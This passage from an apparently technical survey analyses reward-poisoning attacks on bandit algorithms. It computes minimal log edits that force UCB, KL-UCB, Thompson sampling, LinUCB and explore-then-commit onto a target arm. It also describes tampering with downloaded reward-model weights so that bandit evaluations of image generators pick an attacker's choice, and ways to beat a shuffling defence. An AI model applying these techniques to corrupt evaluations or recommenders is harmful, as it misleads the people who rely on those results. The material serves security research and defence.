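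m*·(x − x̄*)² + Σ mₐ·(x̄ₐ − Lₐ(x))²

with the sum taken over the rivals above their limits. Only x is unknown. The expression need not be convex in x, so the attacker should scan the whole range instead of stopping at the first minimum, but scanning one number is cheap however many arms there are (own derivation).

When rewards are clicks, the attacker searches over whole numbers. Suppose a log has 70 clicks in 700 showings of article A and 15 clicks in 300 showings of article B, the target. With c = 0, the KL-UCB indices in round 1,001 are 0.147 for A and 0.111 for B. For each number of false clicks added to B, the attacker calculates how many of A's clicks must also be removed. The smallest successful attack changes nine records, for example by adding nine false clicks to B. If the site showed the article with the higher click rate instead, the attacker would need to change sixteen (own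 calculations).

A bounded reward range hinders attacks on KL-UCB less than attacks on UCB. Under UCB, a rival with very few pulls can have a bonus too large for any permitted edit to overcome. KL-UCB's index always stays between 0 and 1. If the attacker sets all the target's rewards to 1 and all the rivals' rewards to 0, the target's index is 1 and a rival's is 1 − t^(−1/mₐ), which is always lower. For a rival with 4 pulls in round 1,001, it is 0.82 (own calculation). An attack therefore exists on any log in which every arm has been tried, provided the margin is small enough.

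KL-UCB can also be slow to recover. Garivier and Cappé describe how this happens without an attacker. The best arm starts with low rewards by chance, so the learner rarely chooses it and has few chances to correct the mistake. They say the probability of such an episode typically falls only slightly faster than 1/T. An attacker can cause one deliberately. Suppose A and B have each been shown 200 times, with 20 and 10 clicks, and the attacker erases all of A's clicks. If B's later clicks arrive at exactly 5%, KL-UCB does not show A again until about round 67,000. UCB with the 3σ bonus and σ = 0.5 returns to A after about 100 more showings of B, because its bonuses are much wider at these click rates (own calculations). KL-UCB's narrower confidence bounds give it lower regret, but they also delay its return to A after the attack.

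**UCBoost.** Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *UCBoost*, wanted to avoid solving an equation for every arm in every round. (Fang Liu and Ness Shroff, who wrote the attack paper a year later, are both among the authors.) Their rule computes several indices, each with a different distance function in place of kl, and uses the lowest. One of these distances, 2(p − q)² + (4/9)(p − q)⁴, gives the index

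min{1, x̄ₐ + √(−9/4 + √(81/16 + (9/4)·δₐ))}, with δₐ = (log t + c·log log t)/mₐ

This is the mean plus a function of the counts, capped at 1. Although it looks more complicated than UCB1, used alone it gives linear constraints wherever the cap doesn't bind. Another, based on the Hellinger distance, has a closed form that combines √x̄ₐ with √(1 − x̄ₐ) and is not linear in the mean.

Liu and colleagues' definition of an admissible distance requires that the distance to q not grow as the mean rises towards q, which is the property that the KL-UCB argument relied on. Each index therefore never falls when the mean rises, and neither does the lowest of several. A rival's index is below the target's if at least one of its component indices is, so the upper limit on the rival's mean is the largest of the limits that the components give. The one-number search then works as before, and the only complication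 is the cap. A UCBoost rule built from only the two distances above gives an arm with one or two pulls an index of 1 in round 1,001 even if its rewards are all 0. On a bounded log, the target's index can then equal that arm's but never exceed it (own calculation).

**Bayes-UCB** keeps a posterior distribution for each arm's mean, as Thompson sampling does, but ranks the arms by a high quantile of the posterior instead of a random draw. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this is the (1 − βₜ) quantile, with βₜ of order 1/t. For normal rewards with known σ and an uninformative prior, it equals x̄ₐ + z·σ/√mₐ, where z is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. This is a mean plus a constant, so the constraints are linear. In round 1,001 with βₜ = 1/t, z is 3.1, whereas the 3σ rule multiplies σ/√mₐ by 7.9 (own calculation).

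An informative prior changes the coefficients of the attack constraints but keeps the constraints linear. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) writes the index as the posterior mean plus a confidence width. For normal rewards and a normal prior with variance σ₀², the posterior mean weights the empirical mean by mₐ/(mₐ + σ²/σ₀²) and the prior mean by the remainder. The attacker therefore has to move the empirical mean further to move the index by a given amount. If the prior is equivalent to 16 observations and the target arm has 16 pulls, the required shift doubles (own calculation). Whether the attack requires larger reward changes overall also depends on which arm the prior favours.

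For clicks, the posterior is a beta distribution, and its quantile rises with the number of clicks, though not linearly in the click rate. *Correlated Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2015) gives the quantile level used in the original analysis as 1 − 1/(t·(log T)^c), with c at least 5. The quantile also rises with the empirical mean in all the one-parameter exponential families for which Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, proved Bayes-UCB asymptotically optimal. Raising the empirical mean from p to p′ multiplies the posterior density at parameter θ by a factor proportional to exp(m·(p′ − p)·θ), which grows with θ, so every posterior quantile rises (own derivation). The attacker can use the same search as for KL-UCB.

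*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds* also defines "empirical KL-UCB", which does not belong in this group despite its similar name. Its index depends on the full distribution of an arm's recorded rewards. Two lists of rewards with the same mean can have different indices, so a limit on the mean isn't enough to determine the index.

### Rules that use the sample variance

Click rates near 0 or 1 vary less than those near one half, and a rule that estimates the variance can use smaller bonuses for steadier arms. Auer and colleagues tried this in their experiments. Their UCB-Tuned rule has the bonus

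√((log t/mₐ)·min{1/4, Vₐ}), with Vₐ = sample variance of arm a + √(2·log t/mₐ)

where 1/4 is the largest variance a click can have. It performed substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their tests, but they could not prove a regret bound. *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* later gave the first regret analysis of rules of this kind. The rule from that work, UCB-V, has a bonus with one term proportional to the arm's standard deviation times √(log t/mₐ), and a correction that depends on the counts and the reward range.

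The sample variance contains the squares of the individual rewards, so the index is no longer linear in the attacker's changes. For UCB-V, the attacker's optimization problem is also not convex. The standard deviation is a convex function of the rewards, which causes no difficulty for a rival arm, since the attacker wants that arm's index to be small. But the attacker wants the target arm's index to be large, and when a convex function has to be made large, a standard solver can stop at a solution that changes the rewards more than necessary.

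If the attacker adds the same amount to every reward of an arm, the sample variance does not change, so each bonus stays at its recorded value and the constraints become linear again. The quadratic program then finds the smallest attack of this type. The size of that attack is an upper bound on the minimum over all attacks.

The true minimum can be noticeably lower, because the attacker can also raise the target's index by spreading its rewards out. With a variance term of √(2V·log t/m), the smallest edit, when only a small one is needed, raises the target's high rewards by more than its low ones. Its l2 norm is lower than that of a constant shift by a factor of √(1 + 2·log t/m*). In round 1,001, this is a reduction of 27% for an arm with 16 pulls and under 1% for an arm with 984 (own calculations).

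UCB-Tuned is closer to linear than its formula suggests. When an arm has at most 32·log t pulls, which is 221 in round 1,001, the term √(2·log t/mₐ) alone is at least 1/4. The minimum in the formula is then 1/4, so the bonus is √(log t/(4mₐ)) and doesn't depend on the sample variance. A rarely pulled target will usually be in this range. The variance does affect the bonus of a rival with 984 pulls, but that bonus stays between 0.029 and 0.042 whatever the rival's rewards are (own calculations), so an attacker who ignores the variance can't lose much.

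Constant shifts are less effective when the system clips rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which these rules assume. Suppose the target has 20 records, 8 of them clicks, and the attacker adds 0.2 to each. The clicks stay at 1 and the non-clicks become 0.2, so the mean rises from 0.4 to 0.52, but the standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.39. With the variance term above, UCB-V's index rises by only 0.04 in round 1,001. If the target has 5 records, 2 of them clicks, the same edit lowers its index. Changing one of the 20 records from a non-click to a click raises the index by 0.056, with a total reward change of 1, compared with 2.4 for the clipped shift (own calculations).

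Clipping also shrinks a rival's bonus, but for a rival the smaller bonus helps the attacker. Subtracting 0.2 leaves non-clicks at 0 and lowers clicks to 0.8, so both the mean and the standard deviation fall. In UCB-Tuned, a target with at most 32·log t pulls has the same bonus with or without clipping, so clipping affects it only by making the change in its mean smaller.

### Explore-then-commit

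In the simplest version of explore-then-commit, which Garivier and colleagues call a fixed design, the learner pulls each arm exactly n times in the test phase. The attacker edits the log after the last test round and before the learner compares the means. The learner adds no bonus to the means, so the constraint is x̄* + s* ≥ x̄ + s + ξ, as for epsilon-greedy.

With two arms and equal counts, m = m* = n, and the factor √(m·m*/(m + m*)) becomes √(n/2). Leaving out the margin, the costs are

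l1 cost = n·D

l2 cost = D·√(n/2)

where D is the gap between the recorded means. The l1 cost is the same however the attacker divides the work between the arms, because a shift of s in either mean takes a total change of n·s. The l2 cost is lowest when each mean moves by half the gap. Moving only the target's mean costs D·√n, about 41% more.

With n = 200, D = 0.2, T = 100,000 and a reward standard deviation of 0.5, the attack changes the rewards by 40 in l1 norm and 2.0 in l2 norm. On a click log, the attacker would have to change 41 of the 400 records, including one to break the tie. The learner then pulls the target in all remaining 99,600 rounds. If the true gap is also 0.2, it loses 19,920 in expected reward. Without the attack, a test of this length would pick the wrong arm with a probability of about 3 in 100,000 (own calculations).

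The test length in this example is realistic. Garivier and colleagues give a formula for choosing n when the designer knows the gap, which here yields 154 pulls per arm (own calculation). For large T the best n is about 4σ²·log T/Δ², so the l1 cost of the attack grows only with log T. On average this cost equals n·Δ, the reward the learner gave up by testing the inferior arm.

The edit has a lasting effect because the learner commits after the comparison and uses no further rewards, so honest rewards cannot undo it. UCB, by contrast, keeps comparing the arms. On the same problem, an idealised UCB learner with the 3σ bonus would have pulled the rival about 318 times and the target about 82 times after 400 rounds. Its indices would typically differ by around 0.01, so the attacker could get the target pulled next with an edit whose l2 norm is about 0.08. To keep the learner on the target until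 round 100,000, the attacker would have to subtract about 0.47 from each of the rival's 318 rewards, an edit with an l1 norm of 149 and an l2 norm of 8.4 (own calculations, without noise in the later rewards).

So it takes less corruption to fool UCB once, because its counts are unequal and its indices are balanced, but less to make explore-then-commit choose the wrong arm permanently, even though its equal counts make each comparison harder to reverse. A fixed design also lets the attacker plan ahead. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) notes, when restating the bounds for these algorithms, that the allocation is fixed until the test ends. An attacker who knows n can therefore calculate the factor √(n/2) before the first visitor arrives, although D is known only at the end.

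Some versions stop exploring when the data are clear enough. For an unknown gap and rewards with unit variance, Garivier and colleagues have the learner stop once the two means differ by more than √(4·log(T/(2n))/n), where n now counts the pulls of each arm so far. In the example, after rescaling for the standard deviation of 0.5, this happens at around n = 146. An attacker who edits the log after the learner has stopped needs an edit with an l1 norm of 29 and an l2 norm of 1.7. If the learner reruns the stopping test on the edited log, a bare lead for the target would only restart exploration, so the attacker has to give the target as large a lead as the rival had, which doubles both norms (own calculations).

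### Thompson sampling

Because Thompson sampling chooses by random draws, the attacker can only make the target likely to win. With the standard posterior for normal rewards, arm a's draw has mean x̄ₐ and variance σ²/mₐ, where x̄ₐ now stands for the mean after the attack. The difference between a rival's draw and the target's is also normal, with mean x̄ₐ − x̄* and variance σ²·(1/mₐ + 1/m*). The rival's draw is therefore the higher of the two with probability

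Φ((x̄ₐ − x̄*)/(σ·√(1/mₐ + 1/m*)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The learner pulls some other arm only if at least one rival's draw beats the target's. The exact probability is an integral over a product of K − 1 such functions, which Liu and Shroff describe as complicated to compute and analyse. They instead use the union bound, which caps this probability at the sum of the K − 1 probabilities that each rival's draw beats the target's. If that sum is at most δ, the learner pulls the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ below one half, every term in the sum is below 0.5, so the target's mean must exceed every rival's. Φ is convex in that region, so the attacker's problem has a quadratic objective and a convex constraint.

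In their appendix Liu and Shroff tighten this further by requiring each term to be at most δ/(K − 1). Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives

x̄* ≥ x̄ₐ + z·σ·√(1/mₐ + 1/m*) for every other arm a

where z is the 1 − δ/(K − 1) quantile of the standard normal. The counts are known, so the last term is a constant, and the attacker is back to the linear constraints for epsilon-greedy with a wider margin for each rival.

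With two arms there is only one rival, the union bound is exact, and so is the tightened version. The l2 cost also takes a simple form. The margin contains √(1/m + 1/m*), which is the reciprocal of the factor √(m·m*/(m + m*)) that turns a gap into a cost, and the two cancel:

l2 cost = (x̄ − x̄*)·√(m·m*/(m + m*)) + z·σ

with the recorded means on the right. The attacker pays what epsilon-greedy would cost, plus zσ, whatever the counts are. For the log with 984 and 16 pulls, means of 0.6 and 0.4, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.79 + 0.16 = 0.96 after rounding (own derivation and calculation).

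With more arms, both steps make the attack somewhat larger than necessary. If four rivals share δ = 0.05 equally, z is 2.24. If only one of them has any real chance of beating the target, the attacker could give it almost the whole tolerance and use a z of about 1.64, reducing the l2 cost by roughly 0.6σ (own calculation). The union-bound program makes this adjustment automatically, but the linear version does not.

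Liu and Shroff's printed constraints have σ³ where the standard posterior gives σ, because of a stray σ² in their posterior mean. At σ = 0.1, the value in their simulations, the printed margin is a hundred times too small for a standard learner. In the two-arm log, it would give the target a lead of 0.0004 instead of 0.041, and the learner would pull the target about 51% of the time instead of 95% (own calculation). If their code follows the printed formula, the poisoning effort they report is probably too low for standard Thompson sampling. The method is sound, and correcting the constant doesn't affect whether the attack exists or whether the constraint is convex.

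A learner that updates its posterior only nightly pulls the target with probability at least 1 − δ in every round until the next update, whereas one that updates after each round recovers quickly. In the two-arm example, the attack raises the target's mean to 0.638, against 0.596 for the rival. But the target has only 16 records, so four unpoisoned rewards of 0.4 bring its mean back below the rival's (own calculation).

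### The rules side by side

The last column assumes the cheapest attack on the next pull and a learner that updates after every round.

| Rule | Form of the constraint | Attack found | How long the effect lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB1, MOSS | Linear in the shifts | Exact | Usually one pull |
| UCB2 | Linear in the shifts | Exact, at the start of an epoch | One epoch |
| KL-UCB, UCBoost | Upper limit on each rival's mean once the target's mean is fixed | Exact, by a search over one number | Usually one or a few pulls |
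| Bayes-UCB, normal rewards | Linear in the shifts | Exact | Usually one pull |
| Bayes-UCB, clicks | Upper limit on each rival's clicks once the target's clicks are fixed | Exact, by a search over one number | Usually one or a few pulls |
| UCB-V | Not convex; linear if each arm's rewards all move by the same amount | Sufficient | Usually one pull |
| UCB-Tuned | Linear for arms with at most 32·log t pulls; otherwise depends on the variance | Sufficient, and close to exact for a rarely pulled target | Usually one pull |
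| Explore-then-commit, fixed n | Linear in the shifts | Exact | All remaining rounds |
| Thompson sampling, normal rewards | Convex under the union bound; linear after tightening | Sufficient; exact with two arms | A few pulls |

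## Linear contextual bandits and learned reward models

The rules so far treat every visitor alike. A news site usually has some information about each visitor, and a linear contextual bandit uses it. The site describes each visitor by a vector x of d numbers and assumes that article a's expected reward is x·θₐ, where θₐ is that article's unknown weight vector.

### Poisoning LinUCB

LinUCB, the standard algorithm for this setting, estimates each article's weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights:

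θ̂ₐ = Vₐ⁻¹Xₐᵀyₐ, with Vₐ = XₐᵀXₐ + λI

Each row of Xₐ describes one visitor who was shown article a, and yₐ lists the rewards from those visitors. The index for a new visitor x is

x·θ̂ₐ + αₐ·√(xᵀVₐ⁻¹x)

The second term is the exploration bonus, which is large when few visitors resembling x have seen the article. In LinUCB and in OFUL, the closely related algorithm that Ma and colleagues attacked, the multiplier αₐ does not depend on the rewards.

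The attacker picks a target visitor, with vector z, and wants the site to show that visitor the target article. Adding Δₐ to the rewards in yₐ changes the estimate for z by zᵀVₐ⁻¹XₐᵀΔₐ, which is linear in Δₐ. The bonuses are constants, as in plain UCB. With a star for the target article and ξ for the margin, the constraint is

z·θ̂* + zᵀV*⁻¹X*ᵀΔ* + bonus* ≥ z·θ̂ₐ + zᵀVₐ⁻¹XₐᵀΔₐ + bonusₐ + ξ for every other article a

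where the estimates are those before the attack. Minimising the sum of squared changes under these constraints is again a quadratic program.

The earlier formulas for the smallest attack also carry over (own derivation). The estimate for z weights article a's past rewards by the vector uₐ = XₐVₐ⁻¹z. In an empirical mean, every weight is 1/mₐ. In LinUCB, a reward gets more weight if the visitor resembled z, and negative weight if the visitor's vector points the other way. The smallest change in l2 norm that moves the estimate by s is proportional to these weights and has norm s/‖uₐ‖. So 1/‖uₐ‖² replaces the pull count and could be called an effective count. With two articles, the smallest attack still has l2 norm D·√(m·m*/(m + m*)), where m and m* are now effective counts.

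When λ is small, ‖uₐ‖ is nearly equal to √(zᵀVₐ⁻¹z), which LinUCB multiplies by αₐ to get the bonus. The attacker can therefore move the most uncertain estimates most easily. Context makes uncertain estimates common. For example, if 200 visitors with unit-length vectors are spread evenly over ten dimensions and λ is 1, the effective count for any one visitor is only about 22 (own calculation).

Ma and colleagues first tested the attack on simulated data with five arms, ten dimensions and 1,000 logged rounds, always targeting the arm with the lowest index. All 100 attacks succeeded, with a median poisoning effort ratio of 0.26. The predicted ratio for a typical draw, based on the effective count of 22, is about 0.23 (own calculation). Ma and colleagues interpret the median as the attacker manipulating about 26% of the rewards, but the ratio compares two norms and doesn't count manipulated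 rewards. The smallest-norm attack changes nearly every reward of the arms it touches, most of them slightly.

In one trial, the five arms had indices of 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818 before the attack. The attack raised the second arm's index to 0.605, lowered the third and fifth to 0.604, and left the first and fourth unchanged. This is the single-level solution derived earlier for the plain bandit.

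### The Yahoo! log

For real data, Ma and colleagues used a click log from Yahoo!'s front page. They used about three hours of visits from 1 May 2009, when the pool of 20 articles did not change, and let the attacker edit the first 8,000. Each visitor had a six-dimensional vector. They attacked three visitor profiles separately, again targeting the article with the lowest index.

Because clicks are 0 or 1, finding the smallest attack is a combinatorial problem. Ma and colleagues let each poisoned reward take any value between 0 and 1, solved the resulting convex program, and rounded the solution. They tried 10,000 rounding thresholds and kept the one that changed the fewest records while still making the bandit pull the target arm. The resulting attack works, but a smaller one may exist.

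| Target profile | Appearances in the test data | Records changed | Poisoning effort ratio | Test visitors who get a different article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 (1.0%) | 0.572 | 54% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 (0.1%) | 0.189 | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 (0.2%) | 0.275 | 50% |

All the changes were false clicks added to the target article. The percentages make the attack look smaller than it is, because most records in a click log are zeros. For click data, the effort ratio is the square root of changed records over genuine clicks, so all three rows imply about 251 clicks in the whole log. The 82 false clicks are therefore a third as many as the genuine ones (own calculation). (The printed sample sizes are also inconsistent. Ma and colleagues report 163,667 remaining visits out of 243,667, which would fit a log of 80,000, but their percentages use 8,000.)

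The last column shows a side effect that does not occur in the plain bandit. Changing an article's weights to capture one visitor also changes its index for other visitors. In simulations with five arms, the median share of affected visitors fell from 44% to 9% and then to under 4% as the number of dimensions rose. Ma and colleagues suggest that a defender could look for such side effects, which would work best against the two attacks in the table that redirected half the audience.

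The attack is impossible for some visitors. If z is orthogonal to every past visitor who saw the target and to every past visitor who saw a particular rival, changing either article's rewards does not affect that article's estimate for z. If the rival's bonus plus the margin is also larger than the target's bonus, no edit can succeed. Ma and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle when rewards are unbounded. With plenty of data, it disappears except for a visitor whose vector is all zeros.

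### When shared weights block the attack

Each article has its own weights in this model, so lowering A's rewards doesn't change the estimate for B. In another common version, the linear stochastic bandit, the feature vectors describe the articles instead, and all articles share one weight vector θ, so a single false reward changes the estimates of several articles. The estimates are still linear in the rewards, but the attacker's constraints can now contradict one another.

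For a small example, take three articles described by how much politics and how much sport they contain:

- A is all politics, (1, 0)
- B is all sport, (0, 1)
- C is half of each, (½, ½)

With true weights of 0.10 and 0.04, the click rates of A, B and C are 10%, 4% and 7%. Suppose the attacker's target is C. Under any weights, C's estimate is the average of A's and B's, so it cannot exceed both. C's bonus is also always below the average of the other two bonuses. LinUCB therefore never ranks C first, no matter how many rewards the attacker falsifies or by how much (own derivation). Without B, the attack would be easy, because the attacker could make the learner estimate the weights as 0.02 and 0.12, which keeps C at its true 7% and lowers A to 2%.

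C could never be the best article under honest rewards either. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives a less obvious case. The target is (0, 1), its rivals are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true weights are (1, 1), so the target's true reward is 1. The rivals' vectors add up to four times the target's, so their estimates must add up to four times its estimate. If the learner's estimate for the target is correct, at least one rival has an estimate of 2 or more, above the target's 1. If the target's true reward were −1, the attacker could lower both rivals' estimates to −2 and succeed (own calculation).

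The learner must believe the truth about the target because of the attacker's goal and budget. Wang, Xu and Wang study an observing attacker who wants T − o(T) pulls of the target at a total l1 cost of o(T). The learner then collects about T rewards from the target, and a sublinear amount of corruption cannot keep their average away from the true mean. So the attacker needs some false weight vector θ̃ that gives the target its true mean μ* and every other arm less. They turn this into a convex program:

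maximise ε subject to

θ̃·x* = μ*

θ̃·xₐ + ε ≤ μ* for every other arm a

‖θ̃‖ ≤ 1

Here xₐ is the feature vector of arm a, and the last line keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. An environment is attackable exactly when the largest ε is positive.

If the program finds a suitable θ̃, the attacker replaces the rewards of the other arms with draws generated from θ̃ and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. Any learner with sublinear regret will then treat the target as best and pull the others only o(T) times, so the attacker changes only o(T) rewards, each by a bounded amount. The converse is harder to prove. Wang, Xu and Wang show that under LinUCB, the target's exploration bonus shrinks faster than the bonuses of the neglected arms. To keep winning, the target needs an estimated reward strictly above the others, which would require a suitable θ̃, and in this case none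 exists.

They conclude that some environments are intrinsically robust, which is true only in a limited sense. They call an environment unattackable if at least one algorithm with sublinear regret resists every attack of o(T) cost, and their example of such an algorithm is LinUCB. A site that ran plain UCB on the same three arms, ignoring the feature vectors, would still be vulnerable to Jun and colleagues' attack. The protection comes from the learner's assumption that rewards are linear in the features, because no linear model fits the combination of rewards that the attacker needs.

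Ignoring the limit on the length of θ̃, the program fails, and the attack is blocked, exactly when some weighted average of the rivals' vectors equals c times the target's vector, with c·μ* ≥ μ* (own derivation). In the example with A, B and C, c is 1, and in Wang, Xu and Wang's example it is 2. In a plain bandit, every arm has its own feature, so no weighted average of the rivals' vectors is a multiple of the target's. The attack is therefore never blocked, which agrees with Wang, Xu and Wang's corollary.

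If all the feature vectors have the same length, as when an engineer normalises them, and the target's true mean is positive, the attack always works. This is because an average of different vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them, which puts c below 1. The attacker can use a θ̃ that points in the target's direction, so that the other arms' rewards fall as their resemblance to the target decreases (own derivation). Shared weights therefore don't protect a recommender with normalised features, since click rates are positive.

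For their simulations, Wang, Xu and Wang drew 30 unit-length arms in ten dimensions and redrew the environment until it was attackable. By the argument above, an environment is always attackable when the target's true mean is positive, but only about 2% of the time when it is negative (own calculation). The experiments confirm that the attacks work with sublinear total corruption in attackable environments, but they don't show how common blocked environments are in practice.

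An attacker who doesn't know the true weights can still succeed. In the first √T rounds of Wang, Xu and Wang's attack, the attacker replaces all rewards with ones that make the target look best. The learner mostly pulls the target, and the attacker records the target's true rewards, estimates μ* and solves the program. The attacker then switches to the resulting θ̃ and, at the next pull of the target, makes one large correction that cancels the false rewards from the first phase. That correction grows with the number of earlier target pulls, so the attack needs unbounded rewards. Against LinUCB, the total size of the reward changes and the number of non-target pulls are both at most of order T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. A robust linear algorithm raises the bound to T^(4/5).

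These are upper bounds for one attack, and another attack may need less corruption. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives much lower orders for LinUCB under a different kind of attack, which swaps the learner's chosen action and leaves the rewards alone. A white-box attacker makes on the order of log² T swaps, and a black-box attacker makes on the order of log³ T.

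### Poisoning the model that computes the reward

In some newer applications, researchers use bandits to compare image generators or language models. Pulling an arm produces an image or a text, and the reward is the score that a separate reward model gives it. This model is often a neural network that the researchers have downloaded from a public repository such as Hugging Face. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker who changes the network's weights before the comparison starts but cannot edit the stored outputs or interfere with the learner.

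In the simplest case, each output is a vector X of d numbers and its reward is w·X. The attacker replaces w with w + δ and wants δ to have the smallest possible l2 norm. The stored outputs have a fixed order, so the n-th pull of an arm always returns the n-th output in that arm's log. If S is the average of the outputs an arm has returned so far, the arm's empirical mean is (w + δ)·S, which is linear in δ.

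Suppose the attacker wants to dictate every choice that UCB makes over T rounds. The plan itself fixes how many pulls each arm has had at every point, so the attacker can calculate all the averages and exploration bonuses in advance. In round t, the planned arm beats a rival if

(w + δ)·(S_planned − S_rival) > √(2·log t)·(1/√N_rival − 1/√N_planned)

where N is the number of pulls so far. If this holds against every rival, UCB makes the planned choice, the counts stay as planned, and the next round's constraints are still valid. UCB pulls each of the K arms once at the start, which leaves T − K rounds with K − 1 rivals each. The attacker therefore faces (T − K)(K − 1) linear constraints. With three arms and 100 rounds, there are 194.

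When a log is edited, later honest rewards dilute the edit. Altering the reward model avoids this dilution because the altered model also scores every later output.

Hosseini and colleagues also describe two attacks that need fewer constraints and aim only to keep the learner away from the best arm. The first compares the best arm with one planned alternative per round, which takes T − K constraints. With three or more arms, it is not guaranteed to succeed, because the learner may choose a different inferior arm from the one planned, making the counts in later constraints wrong. The second, the online score-aware attack, simulates the learner and adds a constraint only when the learner would otherwise choose the best arm. The constraint requires the runner-up to score higher. In their runs, the number of constraints grew roughly with log T, up to T = 100,000. They leave the theory of this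 attack open.

### Why more dimensions help the attacker

The attacker can adjust d weights. Hosseini and colleagues give a proof that a solution exists with probability 1 when d is at least K·T, provided the outputs vary in every direction. Their proof treats all the constraints as linearly independent, but they cannot be with three or more arms in a run of any length. The 194 constraints in the example are built from at most 99 outputs, so many of them depend on the others.

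The conclusion still holds, and even d ≥ T is enough (own derivation). If the outputs have a continuous distribution and there are no more of them than dimensions, they are linearly independent with probability 1, and the attacker can give each one any score. To force a given plan, the attacker chooses the scores so that, at every point, arms whose next planned pull is sooner have higher averages. The arm due next then has the highest average, and if the gaps between the averages are large enough, the bonuses cannot change the order.

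The second theorem concerns the size of the change. For outputs with independent features of unit variance, Hosseini and colleagues bound the norm of δ by a quantity of order

T^(3/2)·√(log T·log d)/√(K·d)

which shrinks as 1/√d when T and K are fixed. This proof also relies on the independence of the constraints, but the construction above gives the same rate in d (own derivation). The bound is loose. With T = 100 and K = 3, even without the logarithms and the unknown constant, d would have to exceed 333,000 before the bound fell below 1, the length of a normalised w (own calculation). Most of their synthetic tests used between 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions, so the theorem explains the trend in the required change better than its size.

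Explore-then-commit shows more directly why dimension matters. Suppose the learner tests two generators n times each and the attacker must close a gap D between their average scores. This takes one constraint, and the smallest δ has norm D divided by the length of the difference between the two average outputs. Random variation alone gives that difference a length of about √(2d/n), so

norm of δ ≈ D·√(n/(2d))

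The attack requires a change with an l2 norm of D·√(n/(2d)) (own derivation), which is the norm required to edit the rewards directly, D·√(n/2), divided by √d. With n = 5 and D = 1, the required norm is 0.05 for d = 1,000 and 0.016 for d = 10,000. As in the plain bandit, a smaller sample reduces the change the attacker needs to make.

The scores change just as much as they would if the attacker edited them one by one. The weight change can be small because an output with 10,000 independent features is a long vector, so moving w slightly in its direction changes its score a lot. The same move hardly affects another output's score, because two random vectors in 10,000 dimensions are almost orthogonal. The attacker is in effect fitting the noise in one log. If n is very large, this noise averages out, and the attacker has to change the difference between the two generators' average scores. The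 norm of the weight change then approaches D divided by the distance between the generators' mean outputs, which doesn't shrink unless that distance grows with d (own derivation).

### Neural reward models and other learners

Although a neural network's output is not linear in its weights, neural tangent kernel theory shows that, for a wide network with random initial weights, a small weight change δ alters the score of an output X by approximately the score's gradient times δ. The error shrinks as the network gets wider. Replacing X with this gradient in the constraints gives the same quadratic program, with the number of weights in place of d. In Hosseini and colleagues' synthetic test with one hidden layer, the attack reached a 100% success rate once the layer had more than 750 neurons.

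They report a 100% success rate for all three attacks on UCB with synthetic data, for both linear and neural reward models, but don't define the success rate. It is about 25% with no attack, so it probably measures the share of rounds in which the learner avoids the best arm. Adding random noise to the weights left the rate at about 25% even when the noise was large, so the direction of the change to the weights matters far more than its size.

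Explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy also failed in every configuration tested. Against explore-then-commit, the attacker only has to make the target arm's average exceed the best arm's when the test phase ends. With K > 2 arms, forcing the learner to choose a particular arm would take K − 1 such constraints, but one is enough to stop it from committing to the best arm. Hosseini and colleagues used only five test pulls per arm, which favours the attacker.

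The attack on epsilon-greedy does nothing in random exploration rounds and lifts the runner-up above the best arm in all others. Since the attacker acts before the run starts, they seem to need to know which rounds will be random and which arms the learner will draw in them, for example from a fixed random seed. The reported success is therefore weaker evidence that the attack works on a learner whose random draws are secret.

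Two algorithms designed to tolerate corrupted rewards also failed, under weight changes with norms of about 0.3 and 0.2. They were designed for attackers who corrupt a limited amount or share of the rewards, but a tampered reward model can alter all of them.

For a more realistic test, Hosseini and colleagues compared five image generators, including three versions of Stable Diffusion, on 30 prompts, with 100 stored images per generator and prompt. They attacked two public reward models, one rating how well an image matches its prompt and the other rating aesthetic quality, by changing only a small subset of each model's weights. The attack's success rate was between 90% and 100% for about 80% of prompts. In one example with the aesthetic model, UCB consistently selected Stable Diffusion 3 before the attack and Openjourney after it.

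These results are stronger evidence than the synthetic ones because they come from pretrained networks, while the theory covers wide networks with random weights. About one prompt in five still fell below 90%. The experiment also used only 100 stored images per generator, so the attacker had few outputs to fit.

### Shuffling, white-box access and the order of the log

Hosseini and colleagues propose that the evaluator randomly shuffle part of the log before running the bandit. Shuffling a quarter of the first T outputs considerably reduced the success of all three attacks, and shuffling a half or three quarters reduced it further. They call this a partial defence and do not offer a complete one.

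Shuffling works because the constraints contain averages of the first few outputs in a known order. A different order changes those averages, which changes UCB's early choices and all the later counts. But with explore-then-commit, rearranging the same n outputs within the test phase has no effect because their average stays the same, so shuffling helps only if it brings other outputs into the test phase (own observation).

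The reported tests appear to use attacks computed for the original order. An attacker who expects shuffling could lower the score of every stored output from the best generator, so their order would not matter. For 100 outputs with 10,000 independent features, lowering all the scores by 1 takes a weight change of norm about 0.1 (own calculation), which is small compared with a w of length 1. Shuffling may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who plans for it. Generating new outputs would be a better defence, because the attacker cannot fit noise in images that do not yet exist.

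White-box access to the reward model gives the attacker the starting scores and gradients needed to write down the constraints. Without them, the attacker could only make random changes, which achieve nothing. Access to the stored outputs lets the attacker fit the noise in those outputs, so a small change to the weights is enough. Knowing the order and the learning rule adds control over individual choices. An attacker who knew only the weights and had to use their own images would lose most of the advantage of high dimension and would have to change the model's average preferences between the generators (own derivation).

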